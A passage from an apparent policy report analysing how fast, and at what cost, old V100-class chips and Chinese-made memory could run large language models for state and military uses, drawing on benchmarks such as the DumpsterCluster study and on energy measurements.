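Batching also saves less reading in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has eight "expert" blocks in each layer and sends each token through two. To generate a token for one user, the chip reads a quarter of the expert parameters. For a batch of eight users, it reads about 90% of them if the tokens are assigned to experts at random.

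Speculative decoding lets a single user benefit from the idle arithmetic capacity too. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, as if they were part of a prompt. If it accepts most of them, it produces several tokens for one read of its parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% within the Llama family. At 80%, he estimates that the method lets a 70-billion-parameter Llama produce 66% more tokens at the same cost per token. A V100 has enough spare arithmetic capacity to check a handful of drafted tokens, so the method doesn't require a newer chip.

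Some chip designers now think the industry has focused too much on arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls the usual design, a very large die with high peak FLOP/s and many memory stacks, a "mismatch" for decode. It recommends work on memory and faster connections between chips instead, neither of which depends mainly on having the smallest transistors.

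### Why adding chips doesn't remove the wait

Larger models have to be split across several chips, which can read their shares at the same time. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Eight V100s can together read 7,200 GB a second, so reading the model takes 9.7 milliseconds per token, which limits them to 103 tokens a second for one user. The limit for eight H100s is 383 tokens a second.

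The real difference is smaller because the chips also have to communicate. Each chip holds a slice of every layer, and they must combine their partial results before any can continue. These exchanges involve very little data when there is only one user, but each has a fixed delay that a newer process node does little to shorten.

Erdil built a theoretical model of inference that includes this delay. He assumes that the chips exchange results four times per layer, or 320 times per token in an 80-layer model such as Llama 3 70B. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting each matrix multiplication takes about 4 more. Together, these add 3.5 milliseconds per token on either generation of chip. He also assumes that chips reach 75% of their peak memory bandwidth.

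With those figures, the eight V100s need about 16.4 milliseconds per token and the eight H100s about 6.9. The speeds fall to roughly 61 and 144 tokens a second, so the H100's advantage shrinks from 3.7 times to 2.4. (This is a simplified calculation that leaves out delays which grow with the number of chips.)

Erdil then asked how fast each generation could serve one request if the operator could use any number of chips. More chips reduce the reading time but lengthen the exchanges between them, so beyond a certain number, adding another slows the model. His results for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit parameters are below. The last column multiplies his rental prices by the number of chips.

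| Chip | Maximum tokens a second | Chips needed | Rental price per chip-hour | Rent for the whole group per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 | 102 | $0.42 | $43 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 | $1.50 | $48 |
| H100 | 152 | 24 | $2.10 | $50 |

The H100s are only 45% faster than the V100s, and renting either group costs about the same. A simpler version of Erdil's model explains why the gap is so small. If the operator always chooses the best number of chips for a large model, then

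> minimum time per token ≈ 3 × (total exchange delay)^(2/3) × (time for one chip to read the whole model)^(1/3)

where the exchange delay is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the delay for one hop between chips. Speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. The H100's bandwidth is 3.7 times the V100's, and the cube root of 3.7 is 1.55, close to the ratio of 1.45 in the full model. Doubling the bandwidth alone would make the model about 26% faster.

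Groq's speeds give some independent support for this. The company makes inference chips that keep model parameters in on-chip memory with a bandwidth of up to 80,000 GB/s, about 24 times the H100's. Erdil found that its service was generally only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using Nvidia chips. If bandwidth were the only limit, the gap should have been much larger.

His V100 result is a calculation, and nobody seems to have built a group of 102 V100s to serve one request. The comparison also assumes short inputs and uses fixed delays taken from Nvidia's communication software, which were not measured on each chip generation. With long inputs, bandwidth matters more because the chips must read a large KV cache as well as the model.

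The prices need even more caution. Erdil started from the lowest long-term rates at Nebius, a cloud provider, and assumed that a third of the price was markup. The V100's rental price, like the second-hand prices in the first chapter, is for an old card, but a state manufacturing its own V100 group would need over four times as much processor silicon as for the H100 group. At rated power, the V100s would also draw about 31 kilowatts, compared with 17 for the H100s.

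Few operators would use 102 V100s to serve one user anyway. By the simplified calculation, eight V100s reach more than half the speed of 102. That is ten times as fast as most people read, though an agent would still need 27 minutes to write 100,000 tokens in sequence.

### What one user gets in practice

Small models fit on one chip, so they avoid the delay of communication between chips, but they face another delay. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they wrote for one user at a time on four Nvidia processors, and compared each result with the minimum time that memory bandwidth allows. The table gives the figures for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits, with 2,048 tokens of earlier text.

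| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Minimum time per token | Measured time per token | Share of bandwidth achieved | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% | 16 |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% | 41 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% | 41 |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% | 59 |

The H100 has eleven times the memory bandwidth of the L4 but was less than four times as fast, and the A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was no faster.

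Chen attributes much of this to the time a computer's main processor takes to launch work on the graphics chip. To produce one token, the processor has to launch about 280 small programs, one after another. Each program runs long enough on the L4 for the processor to launch the next one in the meantime, but the H100 finishes so quickly that it often has to wait.

He tested the explanation with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence and replays it with a single command. If launching was the problem, the feature would help the H100 and do little for the L4. In ten runs on the H100, CUDA Graphs cut the average time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, making the chip 26% faster. The L4 became only 3% faster.

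That is good evidence that launch delays matter, but they don't account for the whole gap. Even with the feature on, the H100 took more than two and a half times its memory-limited minimum. Chen also ran the models in PyTorch, a general-purpose AI framework, and specialised inference software may use the H100 better.

Chen did not test a V100, but the V100's memory bandwidth of 900 GB/s is close to the L40S's. If the V100 also reached 72% of its bandwidth, it would generate about 42 tokens a second. The H100 would then be 1.4 times as fast, or twice as fast with CUDA Graphs. This is a rough guess, because the L40S is much newer and has a larger on-chip cache and better software support.

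Nvidia introduced the L4 in 2023 on the same 4 nm-class process as the H100, but gave it cheaper, slower memory. The 12 nm V100 can read its memory three times as fast. When one user runs a model that fits on either chip, the V100 therefore has a higher maximum speed for writing text, despite being two major process generations behind.

Software can matter as much as hardware. Quantizing a model, or storing its parameters in fewer bits, reduces how much data the chip has to read. Going from 16 bits to about 4 cuts the data to about a quarter, which should make decode nearly four times as fast on a chip limited by memory. On the L4, Chen found that one software package achieved almost all of this speedup, cutting the time per token from 62.3 to 17.4 milliseconds, while two others cut it only to 45.2 and 59.4 milliseconds. The fastest package had routines tuned for the L4's generation of chips.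 A state relying on old processors would need programmers who could write similar routines for them.

Chen concludes that an L4 can serve one user far more cheaply than an H100. At the rental rates he quotes, $0.30 and $3.50 an hour, serving that user costs about one-eighth as much on the L4. But he compares a 4-bit model on the L4 with a 16-bit model on the H100, and the H100 could use fewer bits too.

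The H100 also does much better with more users. When Chen gave it four requests at once, each step took only 25% longer, so it produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second. The L4 ran out of memory on the same test. An expensive new chip is a poor choice for a single robot or vehicle, but a data centre can keep it busy with requests from many users.

### Where the fast memory comes from

A state can't get V100-like decode speeds from a 12 nm factory alone, because those speeds also depend on the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, which separate factories make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and American export controls bar all three from selling it to China.

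HBM owes its speed more to a very wide connection than to tiny circuits. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* explains that each stack has a 1,024-bit interface and doesn't need the latest lithography. At 2 billion transfers a second, one stack of HBM2, the generation used in the V100, provides 256 GB/s. Packaging is the difficult part because the manufacturer has to connect the stacked layers through tiny vertical channels in the silicon.

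That 2024 article relayed a report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had already started mass-producing HBM2. The claim now looks premature. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), published in late November, found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and that CXMT's share prospectus didn't list an HBM project.

CXMT is nevertheless close to limited production of HBM3E, a much newer kind. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that, at the end of October 2026, the company planned to begin within two months. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which carries the original Reuters story, reports that only 20% to 30% of the chips met specifications. SK Hynix achieves about 70%. At a 25% yield, CXMT would have to make nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix to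 get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. All this comes from two unnamed people, and CXMT didn't comment.

Even HBM3 would be more than a V100-class processor needs. CXMT could presumably make slower memory with better yields, but it has little reason to do so while Chinese designers of more advanced processors are competing for scarce HBM. The Standard reports that some of them buy it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the quoted price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000.

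Huawei has its own HBM programme. In March 2026 it launched a card with 112 GB of HBM, but hasn't said who makes the memory. It also plans to present a design with twice as many data connections per unit area as the Korean firms' current products, according to Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Companies often present theoretical designs at conferences, and it is unclear how close this one is to production. Meanwhile, China's stocks of foreign HBM are shrinking.

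More supply may come soon from CXMT, which is due to finish an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. But HBM is scarce outside China too, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the worldwide shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

A state without HBM could use ordinary memory instead. CXMT already sells LPDDR5X, a type designed for phones and laptops, rated at up to 10.7 billion transfers a second. A processor with a 256-bit connection to this memory could read about 340 GB/s, a little more than the L4 can. At 4 bits per parameter, that would allow up to 85 tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model, or nearly ten from a 70-billion-parameter one, both faster than most people read.

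The process node still matters, because the circuits that drive the memory sit on the processor, and a 12 nm chip might not be able to run them at full speed. Memory factories also differ by generation. CXMT makes its current products on processes well below 28 nm, and Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst who doubts that a 28 nm memory line under construction in Shenzhen could produce HBM. A state with memory factories as old as its processor factories would lose much of the advantage that the V100 gets from its memory.

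## Fitting a large model onto many small chips

The largest model in the examples so far has 70 billion parameters, but some of the strongest downloadable models are now at least ten times that size. The French AI company Mistral lists its Large 4 as an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of which are used for each token (Mistral, 2026). Mistral released the parameters on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Storing them at 16 bits each would take 132 V100s with 16 GB of memory per card.

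### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes. Quantization cuts that to one byte at 8 bits, or half a byte at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, and rounding every parameter to the same 16 values would ruin the model. The software therefore divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each one, which stretches or shrinks the 16 values to fit the parameters in that block.

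The scale factors take up space too. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 parameters, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per parameter. Some parts of a model may also stay at higher precision. According to Nvidia, only the expert blocks use 4 bits in the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3, the previous model. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the size of Large 4's 4-bit file as about 610 GB. At half a byte per parameter, the file would be 525 GB, and the scale factors and higher-precision parts probably explain the difference.

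| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | 16 GB V100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (arithmetic) | 2,100 GB | 132 |
| 8 bits (arithmetic) | 1,050 GB | 66 |
| 4 bits (arithmetic) | 525 GB | 33 |
| 4 bits (actual file) | about 610 GB | 39 |
| 2 bits (actual files) | 302–378 GB | 19–24 |

Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality the 2-bit files lose. The evidence for 4 bits is better. To find the best use of a card with 24 GB of memory, *Bench360* (Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2025) compared small models at 16 bits with larger ones from the same families at 8 or 4 bits. One comparison was between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits and the 32-billion-parameter version at 4 bits. The larger, compressed models often scored higher on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension, summaries and database queries.

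This comparison is the more useful one for someone with a fixed number of cards, but it doesn't show that quantization is harmless, because the larger models might have done even better at 16 bits.

However, the compressed models could be much slower, with time per token rising by more than 350% in some tests. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen slowed down especially, even though it takes up about as much memory as the other Qwen model and so should take about as long to read. Stuhlmann and colleagues attribute this to the larger model needing more operations per token. The chip also has to unpack the 4-bit numbers before it can use them, and the speed depends heavily on the software, as it did in Chen's tests on the L4.

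Quantization can also reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running that model with the popular open-source program vLLM, recommends 8 bits instead of 4 for inputs over 64,000 tokens, because the developers saw performance drop. They also expect a small loss on image tests. Mistral says this is probably because the calibration, which sets the scale factors, used mainly text. An armed force that wanted a 4-bit model to read radar images or Farsi intercepts would have to test it on that material.

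### Splitting the model between chips

Even at 4 bits, Large 4 needs dozens of V100s, so the operator has to decide which part of the model goes on which chip. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes a new list to the next layer.

In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip holds a few whole layers, runs them, and sends the results to the next chip. In *tensor parallelism*, the method used for the eight-chip speeds in the last chapter, the chips split the work of every layer and exchange partial results as they go.

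When Llama 3 70B runs at 8 bits on eight V100s, the output of each of its 80 layers takes up 16 KB per token, or 11.5 MB for the housing office's 700-token letter. A pipeline sends that output from one chip to the next seven times. With tensor parallelism, a small group of chips can use two exchanges per layer instead of the four that Erdil assumes, but that is still 160 in all. If the chips are connected in a ring, each exchange takes 14 hops, seven to add up the partial results and seven to give every chip the total.

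| | Pipeline parallelism | Tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip holds | 10 whole layers | an eighth of all 80 layers |
| Exchanges per pass through the model | 7 | 160 |
| Data each chip sends for the letter | 11.5 MB | 3.2 GB |
| Minimum time to read the parameters for one new token | 78 ms | 9.7 ms |

The V100's own links carry about 150 GB/s in each direction, so sending 3.2 GB takes about 21 milliseconds. That is tolerable because the arithmetic for the letter takes 98 milliseconds at peak speed. But the servers Cao and colleagues built use these links only within groups of four chips and communicate with each other through 100-gigabit network cards. Over one such card, at 12.5 GB/s, the exchanges would take about a quarter of a second, more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

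A pipeline needs only an ordinary network because it sends little data, but it is slow for a single user. Only one chip at a time can work on that user's next token, so the eight chips read their shares of the model one after another. This limits the user to 13 tokens a second, compared with 103 for tensor parallelism. Running eight requests at once can keep all the chips busy and raise total output to 103 tokens a second, the same rate that tensor parallelism could give a single user.

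For this reason, Erdil leaves pipelines out of his basic model. He argues that running several separate copies of a model usually works better unless memory is the constraint, which he considers rare on Nvidia hardware but common on Groq's chips, which have very little memory each. V100s are similarly short of memory when the model has a trillion parameters. Cao and colleagues chose a pipeline for their cluster. It uses up to 80 stages for a 70-billion-parameter model and needs only 3.125 GB/s between chips.

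Operators can also combine the two methods, using tensor parallelism within each group of chips that have fast links and pipeline parallelism between groups.

### Mixture-of-experts models need many chips but little reading

Large 4 has 128 experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks four of them, and a shared expert also processes every token. As a result, each token uses only about 5% of the model's parameters.

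The operator still has to keep the other 95% in memory because the router can send any token to any expert, according to Spheron, a company that rents out AI processors.

A dense model can take up less memory than Large 4 but read more data for each token. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and needs about 80 GB at 4 bits, according to *Mistral 3.5*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models. Six V100s could hold it but would have to read about 70 GB for every token. Large 4 takes up eight times as much memory but reads only 30 to 50 GB per token, depending on how much of the active part stays at higher precision. A state with plenty of slow chips may therefore get faster replies from Large 4 than from Medium 3.5.

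Batching reduces that advantage, as it does for Mixtral. If routing were random, a batch of 32 users would use nearly two-thirds of the experts at each step.

### A possible layout for Mistral Large 4

Lautier reports that Mistral's 4-bit version requires four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory in total, the same as 48 of the 16 GB V100s.

Each layer has to fit on a single chip, though. DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture-of-experts model, has 61 layers. If Large 4 has about 60, each takes roughly 10 GB at 4 bits, and a 16 GB card has room for only one. A simple pipeline would need about 60 cards, and more than a third of their memory would hold no parameters.

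Groups of four make better use of the space. Each group has 64 GB and can hold five layers, split between its cards by tensor parallelism. Twelve groups, or 48 cards in six servers, then hold the whole model, with about 13 GB per group left over for the KV cache and other working data. (An operator could also put whole experts on different cards and send each token to the right ones, but some cards would then wait while others worked through a queue.)

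Grouping the cards also increases speed. With one layer per card, memory bandwidth would limit a single user to 18 to 30 tokens a second. With groups of four cards, the limit would rise to 70 to 120, not counting the time needed to exchange data between cards and unpack 4-bit numbers. These are calculated maximums, and a real system would be slower, perhaps much slower.

The 48 V100s have about a third more total memory bandwidth than the four B200s. But a single user can't benefit from all of it, because the groups take turns. The V100s also use six times as much processor silicon and draw about 14 kilowatts at their rated power, compared with 4 for the B200s.

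### Number formats that older chips lack

Chips have circuits for multiplying numbers in particular formats. The V100's fast matrix circuits accept only FP16, a 16-bit format. Nvidia added bfloat16, another 16-bit format, with the A100. It added 8-bit floating point with the H100's generation and 4-bit floating point with the B200's.

Many developers now release their models in bfloat16, which takes up the same space as FP16 but covers a far wider range of numbers, with less precision. FP16 can't represent anything above 65,504. The parameters are usually small enough to convert safely, but the intermediate results may not be. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, produce values that overflow in FP16, which can turn the output into nonsense. Programmers can rescale the numbers or run the sensitive steps at 32 bits, but the V100 does 32-bit arithmetic only about an eighth as fast as FP16.

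A chip without 4-bit circuits can still store a 4-bit model. It reads the compressed numbers from memory and converts them to 16 bits just before multiplying. Mistral describes this kind of workaround for the A100 and H100, where the 4-bit version of its Large 3 model saves memory but runs no faster than an 8-bit version. The V100 can use the same approach, with its own conversion routines.

The missing low-precision formats matter mainly in prefill, where arithmetic limits speed. At 16 bits, the B200's peak speed is 18 times the V100's. Moving to 4 bits makes the B200 about four times faster but doesn't speed up the V100, so the ratio grows to about 72. An old cluster that generates text at a reasonable speed may therefore still be very slow to process a long document.

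### Keeping the software working

Nvidia has also stopped supporting the V100 in new versions of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to control its chips. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100's generation, Volta, and two earlier ones. CUDA 12 still works on these chips, and Nvidia can't withdraw copies that people already have.

New models are harder to run on older chips because each new design needs support in the program that runs it. The vLLM guide, for instance, specifies version 0.11.0 or later for Mistral Large 3. vLLM and PyTorch, on which it depends, come as ready-made packages built for recent versions of CUDA and recent chips. A V100 owner who stays on an old release can't load newer models, and one who upgrades may have to compile the new release for the older CUDA version and replace whatever doesn't run. For example, FlashAttention-2, a widely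 used program for the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones, requires an A100 or newer.

So the owner needs programmers who can write replacements for such routines, convert each new model to formats the V100 can use, and check that the output is still correct. This is skilled work, but it doesn't take a large company. Cao and colleagues, a team of six, wrote their own serving program in Rust. A state that made its own 12 nm chips would also need a substitute for CUDA.

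### Using ordinary server memory

Servers built on ordinary processors can hold a large model without HBM. They are slow at AI arithmetic, but a single machine can have hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory. Cao and colleagues' servers, for example, use Intel's Xeon 6138, a 14 nm processor from 2017. A machine with two of these processors and 768 GB of memory could hold the whole 4-bit version of Large 4.

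Together the two processors can read about 256 GB a second, which would limit them to between five and eight tokens a second. With a dense model of the same size, they would generate less than one token every two seconds. Reading the 700-token letter would take almost 20 seconds even at the pair's peak speed of roughly 4 TFLOP/s. The housing office would therefore wait at least about a minute for its 300-token reply, and probably several minutes.

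A mixed arrangement should do better. The parts of the model that every token uses go on a graphics card, and the experts stay in ordinary memory, where the processor reads only the few that each token needs. There is little public evidence of its speed. Thunder Compute, a cloud company with an interest in renting out bigger cards, cites user reports about Mistral Small 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters. With a 24 GB desktop graphics card, most of the model has to sit in ordinary memory, and users report fewer than ten tokens a second. The company considers that good enough for an overnight job but not for interactive use. A server might be faster, because a machine with two Xeon 6138s has twelve memory channels, while a typical desktop has two.

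## What 12 nm graphics processors achieve with current kinds of language model

Most of the speeds in the last two chapters are calculated maximums. Cao and colleagues ran the largest published practical test of V100s, using a 128-card cluster for a year. They call it the DumpsterCluster because they bought every part second-hand. By their figures, it processes 224,000 tokens a second with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about as many as seven or eight H100s. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it processes only 1,512 a second, a thirteenth of what eight H100s achieve.

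### Building and running the cluster

In 2024, the researchers paid about $200 for each 16 GB card and $32,000 for the whole system. By March 2026, the cards cost about $60 each in bulk, and an identical system would have cost $22,000.

The DumpsterCluster runs each model as a pipeline, with each card as one stage. In an ordinary pipeline, two cards stop computing while one passes its results to the other. In the DumpsterCluster, the servers' main processors handle these transfers, fetching the next batch of data while the graphics cards are still working on the current one.

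The old hardware was fairly reliable. The researchers recorded 58 incidents in the year, about one every six days, and fixed 50 of them with a reset or restart. The other eight needed new parts: five main processors, two network cards and one V100. The researchers divide all eight failures by the 128 graphics cards to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but the rate for the V100s alone was only 0.8%. However, they had stress-tested the cards first and removed the weak ones, and they don't report how many.

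### Why the H100's lead varies so much

Cao and colleagues tested three workloads. One had long inputs and short answers (1,259 tokens in, up to 128 out), and another had short inputs and long answers (199 in, up to 1,024 out). The third used 500 real chatbot conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, with about 262 tokens in and up to 180 out. The table shows each system's output divided by its number of chips.

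| Workload | Model | Tokens a second per V100 | Tokens a second per H100 | H100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs, short answers | 8B | 1,750 | 29,343 | 17 times |
| Long inputs, short answers | 70B | 12 | 2,486 | 210 times |
| Short inputs, long answers | 8B | 64 | 11,506 | 181 times |
| Short inputs, long answers | 70B | 20 | 1,297 | 65 times |
| Real conversations | 8B | 168 | 9,312 | 55 times |
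| Real conversations | 70B | 28 | 658 | 24 times |

The H100's lead over the V100 ranges from 17 to 210 times across the rows of the table. It has 3.7 times the V100's memory bandwidth and 7.9 times its arithmetic speed, which alone would give a lead of between 3.7 and 7.9 times in every row. Something else must account for most of the difference.

Memory capacity is part of the answer. When the 70B model writes long answers, its parameters, at 16 bits each, fill 140 GB of the 256 GB on 16 V100s, leaving 116 GB for KV caches. Each conversation needs about 0.4 GB, so around 290 fit at once. To keep all 16 stages of the pipeline busy, the software has to divide these conversations into 16 groups, so each time a card reads its parameters, it serves only 18 conversations. Eight H100s have 500 GB left after loading the model, enough for 1,250 conversations, and with tensor parallelism each read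 can serve all of them.

On these assumptions, memory bandwidth would limit the 16 V100s to about 1,750 tokens a second and the eight H100s to about 52,000. That gives the H100 a 60-fold lead per chip, close to the 65-fold lead in the table. The match may be partly luck, because the systems may not have filled their memory. But the calculation shows how a chip with less than four times the bandwidth can produce 60 times as much text.

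This handicap has little to do with the process node. Nvidia also sold the V100 with 32 GB of memory, using the same 12 nm processor. By the same calculation, 16 of those cards could generate about 5,100 tokens a second, nearly three times as many.

Memory can't explain the 181-fold gap on the 8B model, though. Four V100s have enough memory for about 300 simultaneous conversations with that model and enough bandwidth to generate more than 9,000 tokens a second, but the researchers report only 254. On the same workload, the H100 reached about two-thirds of its limit, while the V100s reached less than 3% of theirs. The cause is probably the V100 software or a test that sent too few requests at once.

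A hobbyist's machine suggests that the cards can do better. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s to a Lenovo* reports 285 tokens a second from four V100s running Qwen3.8-27B, with each card holding its own compressed copy of the model and handling four requests at a time. Cao and colleagues got slightly less from four cards running a model less than a third of the size.

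The 210-fold gap may come partly from inconsistent counting. In the long-input test, the 8B figures must include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Otherwise, each V100 would have done about 300 TFLOP/s, more than twice its peak (unless the software saved work by storing results for repeated parts of the prompts). Long inputs also give more tokens a second than long answers on nearly every system in the tables, as expected if the count includes tokens read. The exception is the 70B model on V100s, where long inputs give fewer. If that long-input result counts only written tokens, the H100's true lead is about 19 times, close to its lead on the small model. This is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms.

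In an older experiment, *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found a much smaller gap between generations. They ran Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama on eight 32 GB V100s and on four A100s. The A100s were only slightly faster, so each did the work of a little over two V100s. In Cao and colleagues' test with long inputs, each A100 does the work of 91 V100s. Samsi and colleagues used basic software and a slow network, which probably held back both kinds of chip, and the A100s had room for larger batches than the researchers used. Even so, the difference between the two results is too large to come from the processors alone.

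The DumpsterCluster paper has other inconsistencies. Its abstract calls the cluster's speed on the 70B model "competitive", although the cluster produced a thirteenth of the H100 system's output with 16 times as many chips. According to the text, the main tests used 100 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, but the tables label the same results as the long-input workload. The figures for 128 cards are exactly 32 times those for four cards and eight times those for 16, which suggests that the researchers multiplied the results of small groups. That is a reasonable estimate if each group runs its own copy of the model, but elsewhere the paper reports that going from four cards to 128 raised output by a factor of only 7.6.

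The H100 results have weaknesses too. On real conversations with the 70B model, eight B200s were eight times as fast as eight H100s, a far bigger gap than expected from their hardware. The researchers tested the B200s with a much newer version of vLLM, so the H100s might also do better with newer software.

Despite these problems, the figures give a rough idea of how many V100s a military job would need. The interception service described earlier collects a million messages a day, or about 5,800 tokens a second. At the reported rate for long inputs, four V100s could run the 8B model on every message. If the 8B model discarded 95% of them, the 70B model would have to read 290 tokens a second, which would take 25 more cards. Doubling the total to cover busy periods gives 58 cards, less than half the cluster. Writing a 100-token summary of every message with the 8B model would take about 19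 more. Using the 70B model to read every message would take nearly 500 cards before allowing for busy periods.

### What a million tokens cost

For the 70B model on long inputs, Cao and colleagues put the V100s' running cost at $0.07 per million tokens with the Chinese electricity mix, against $0.0022 for H100s. Adding the price of the cards, spread over three years, raises these to $0.12 and $0.08. At American electricity prices, the totals are $0.26 for V100s and $0.09 for H100s.

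They quote a market price of $0.88 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama from the cloud company Together AI, and conclude that V100 systems could be "extremely profitable" despite their higher running costs. But the market price also has to cover buildings, staff and idle hours, while their figures assume a cluster running at full speed day and night for three years.

The paper's V100 figure also includes only the $7,680 for the cards, and omits about $14,000 for servers, network equipment and other parts. The electricity figure may be too low as well, because the paper's tables imply only 72 watts per V100, which may be a quarter of the real amount (see the first chapter). The next table corrects for both.

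| Workload (70B model, Chinese electricity) | V100s, as published | V100s, whole system | V100s, whole system and four times the electricity | H100s, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs, short answers | $0.12 | $0.22 | $0.43 | $0.08 |
| Short inputs, long answers | $0.07 | $0.13 | $0.25 | $0.16 |
| Real conversations | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.19 | $0.31 |

The H100 prices also cover only the processors, so the figures in the last column are somewhat low. If the V100 result for long inputs leaves out the tokens the model reads, the V100 costs in the first row are about 11 times too high. The comparison is therefore too uncertain to show which chip is cheaper for the 70B model. Second-hand A100s cost less than either in some tests, and the researchers call them the most cost-effective choice over several years.

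The V100s have a clearer advantage with the 8B model on long inputs. Even with both corrections, a million tokens would cost about $0.003 on the V100s, less than half the cost on the H100.

These differences hardly matter for many military jobs. The 20 million tokens estimated earlier for the busiest day of American strikes on Iran would cost about $9 at the highest price in the table.

Resale prices are also unstable. Cao and colleagues warned that if their idea caught on, demand would push prices up. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (May 2026) described a buyer who paid about $100 for a 16 GB V100. In a later test by another hobbyist, the cards had cost $218 each. At that price, the 128-card cluster would cost about $42,000 if the cost of the other parts stayed the same. *9-летняя видеокарта Nvidia Tesla V100 переживает вторую молодость*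 (October 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that demand had added about $200 to the price of a V100.

These prices don't measure what a state would pay to make such chips. The 16 GB V100 cost $10,000 new, and its March 2026 price was 99.4% lower. If a state could make a similar card for $1,000, then using the paper's speed and electricity figures, the 70B model would cost just over $1 per million tokens on long inputs, which is more than the market price. A state might accept that for secret work it couldn't send to a foreign company.

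### Energy depends on how busy the chip is

Cao and colleagues' carbon figures imply that, with the 70B model on long inputs, V100s use about 1.7 kWh per million tokens and H100s about 0.06 kWh. Correcting for the low wattage would raise the V100 figure to nearly 7 kWh. This is the V100's worst case, and an old chip doesn't always use more energy than a new one.

In *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the power use of two Nvidia cards running versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The T4 is a 12 nm card from 2018 with 16 GB of memory and a power limit of 70 watts. The RTX 6000 Ada is a 5 nm card from 2023 with 48 GB of memory and a power limit of 300 watts.

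The T4 has a third of the newer card's memory bandwidth, but when the cards handled one request at a time, it was only 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2 times slower on the three models. It used 28% less energy than the newer card with the smallest model and 20% less with the largest, but 1.4 times as much with the middle one. The newer card used a lot of power even under light load.

The T4 fell further behind when it handled several requests at once. With four simultaneous requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 11.4 times slower, and it ran out of memory on larger loads. It also used 2.9 times as much energy in some of the multi-request tests. So a T4 might suit a translation device used by one soldier, but it would be a poor choice for a busy server.

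A single energy figure for each chip would therefore be misleading. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using measurements on the H100 and its successor, the H200. Each request uses a fixed amount of energy to read the prompt and start the reply, plus a little more for every token written. A longer reply spreads the fixed amount over more tokens, so energy per token can fall while total energy rises.

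Energy use can also differ widely among mature nodes. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist's tests of three generations of Nvidia card with one mixture-of-experts model and a 128,000-token input. Three V100s used about 0.02 kWh per run. Three 16 nm P100s used twice as much, and 28 nm K80s from 2014 used 0.35 to 0.45 kWh, roughly 20 times as much as the V100s. The node is only part of the reason, because the K80 also has slower memory and no fast 16-bit arithmetic. These figures cover only the graphics cards.

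### How quickly one user gets an answer

*GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether old graphics cards could meet response-time targets for a chatbot. The targets were 200 milliseconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one, or 12.5 tokens a second, which is about twice as fast as most people read. With 300-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, the V100 and T4 met these targets at many request rates. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they could miss the targets whatever the request rate.

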